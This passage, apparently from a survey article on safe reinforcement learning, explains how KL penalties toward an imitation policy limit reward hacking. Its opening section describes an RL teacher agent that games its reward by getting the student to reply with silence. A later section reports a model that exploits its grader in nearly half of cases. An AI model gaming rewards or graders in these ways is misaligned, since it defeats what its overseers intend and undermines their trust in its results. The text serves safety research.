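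With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent exchanges are so short that many fit into one conversation. The teacher used much of its budget early on to establish the silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing it used very little. The teacher drew on the budget again to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more replies. With 10 nats, it could not force the student to stay silent, but it used almost its whole budget pushing towards silence and had moderate success.

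GPT-3.5, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against plain Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against plain Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers also doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, which halved the penalty available per token. Empty replies stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average penalty per token is low.

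Roughly speaking, a budget of 10 nats lets the agent settle on behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from people's than from Mixtral's, as the theory predicts, but they did not check this against Mixtral's training data.

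The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can, for only a small penalty, push a language model into simple behaviour that the model rarely shows by itself. This supports only part of the theory, because the experiment does not show that the best-rewarded behaviour is usually simple. Silence would be simple under any reward. The evidence also comes from one artificial task and six training runs. The researchers discarded a seventh run because it had earned too little reward.

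### Finding the right strength

Later studies have found that a KL penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking may also prevent useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an October 2026 test in which a language model trained without a penalty exploited its grader in 49.8% of cases when prompted as a programmer. A heavy KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within three points of its level before reinforcement learning under all four prompts tested.

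*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found the same conflict when the anchor was a policy already known to be safe. The penalty compared the states and actions each policy visits. If the best policy was very different from the safe one, often no penalty weight both stopped the hacking and allowed the improvement. A perfect model of people would not remove this conflict, since an agent can't be much better than people at a task while behaving almost exactly like them.

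*MONA* points out that developers may also struggle to tell whether they have chosen the right weight if the people overseeing the agent can't detect reward hacking.

The penalty can still be useful. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it, because the penalty kept it away from unfamiliar answers that the reward model overrated. With a deliberately pessimistic reward model, the language model did better without the penalty. Caution about unfamiliar behaviour can therefore come from the reward instead of the penalty.

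### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor, the *pessimistic* imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the person. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all other hypotheses at least as likely. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

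Suppose three leading hypotheses predict that a person at the junction will go with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and wait with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it goes with probability 0.3, waits with probability 0.4 and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. If one leading hypothesis implies that people never reverse, the imitator never reverses on its own.

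As long as the true description of the person is in the leading set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. It follows that

KL(agent‖imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖person),

so an agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. This closes the gap that the silent teacher exploited. The agent must be allowed to decline to act, because sometimes no action is cheap enough.

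An imitator that asks for help needs human attention. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with 531,441 hypotheses about how the agent chooses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left. Only about 12,300 of the steps required a recommendation, so the person still made about 4% of the recommendations.

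The guarantee for harder problems is much weaker. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, |A| the number of possible actions and w the starting weight of the true hypothesis, then

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, requests become rarer, though they may never stop. But in the restaurant example, with α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to rule out a request at every one of the first 32,768 steps. Raising α would reduce the number of requests but make the true hypothesis more likely to drop out of the leading set. Some tasks also leave no time to ask, such as steering a car that is already in the middle of a junction.

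The guarantee also requires the initial hypotheses to include the true description of the person, which the researchers admit is unrealistic in many settings. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues said that how to approximate the imitator with real networks was an open question. They suggest that an ensemble of networks might be a step towards this, but would not rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic. In the door-opening tests described earlier, ensembles also did not provide usable uncertainty estimates in unfamiliar states.

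A practical method based on a similar idea appeared in November 2025. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models of which at least s should be safe, without knowing which ones. The program draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all their probabilities).

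With three models and s = 2, an answer always passes if every model gives it a probability of 0.1. An answer with probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.5 passes only 11% of the time, because one model assigns it a much higher probability than the others do. After R rejected answers, the program returns no answer. The probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average probability of one among the s safest models.

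This method needs several safe models that often produce similar answers, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. It also does not protect against a fault that all the models share, so several clones trained on the same recordings would be a poor choice.

### Learning after imitation

People keep learning throughout their lives, and an agent that does long or original work probably has to as well. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model can't acquire this ability by imitation alone. The model's weights are frozen once training ends, so it would have to reproduce, without changing them, what a learner achieves by changing its own weights over millions of steps.

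Byrnes imagines a language model whose training data contain no trace of linear algebra. Byrnes predicts that even with textbooks on the subject in its prompt, the model could not develop the ideas further, however many notes it wrote, although a student could after weeks or months of study. One commenter replied that the model might learn to write explanations suited to itself, so that each step could build on earlier ones. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it.

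If Byrnes is right, developers who want such an agent have to add another learning process, and Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer applies to the resulting agent. Rewarding the agent for results can erase what it learned from people. The Diplomacy and Hanabi agents that started as clones and then trained for reward without a KL penalty drifted away from human play.

A permanent KL penalty towards the cloned policy would slow this drift, but a learning agent keeps meeting new situations, where the cloned policy is least reliable. Developers could instead keep asking people what they would do in the states the agent reaches, as DAgger does. The agent would then still learn by imitation, but only as fast as people could answer.
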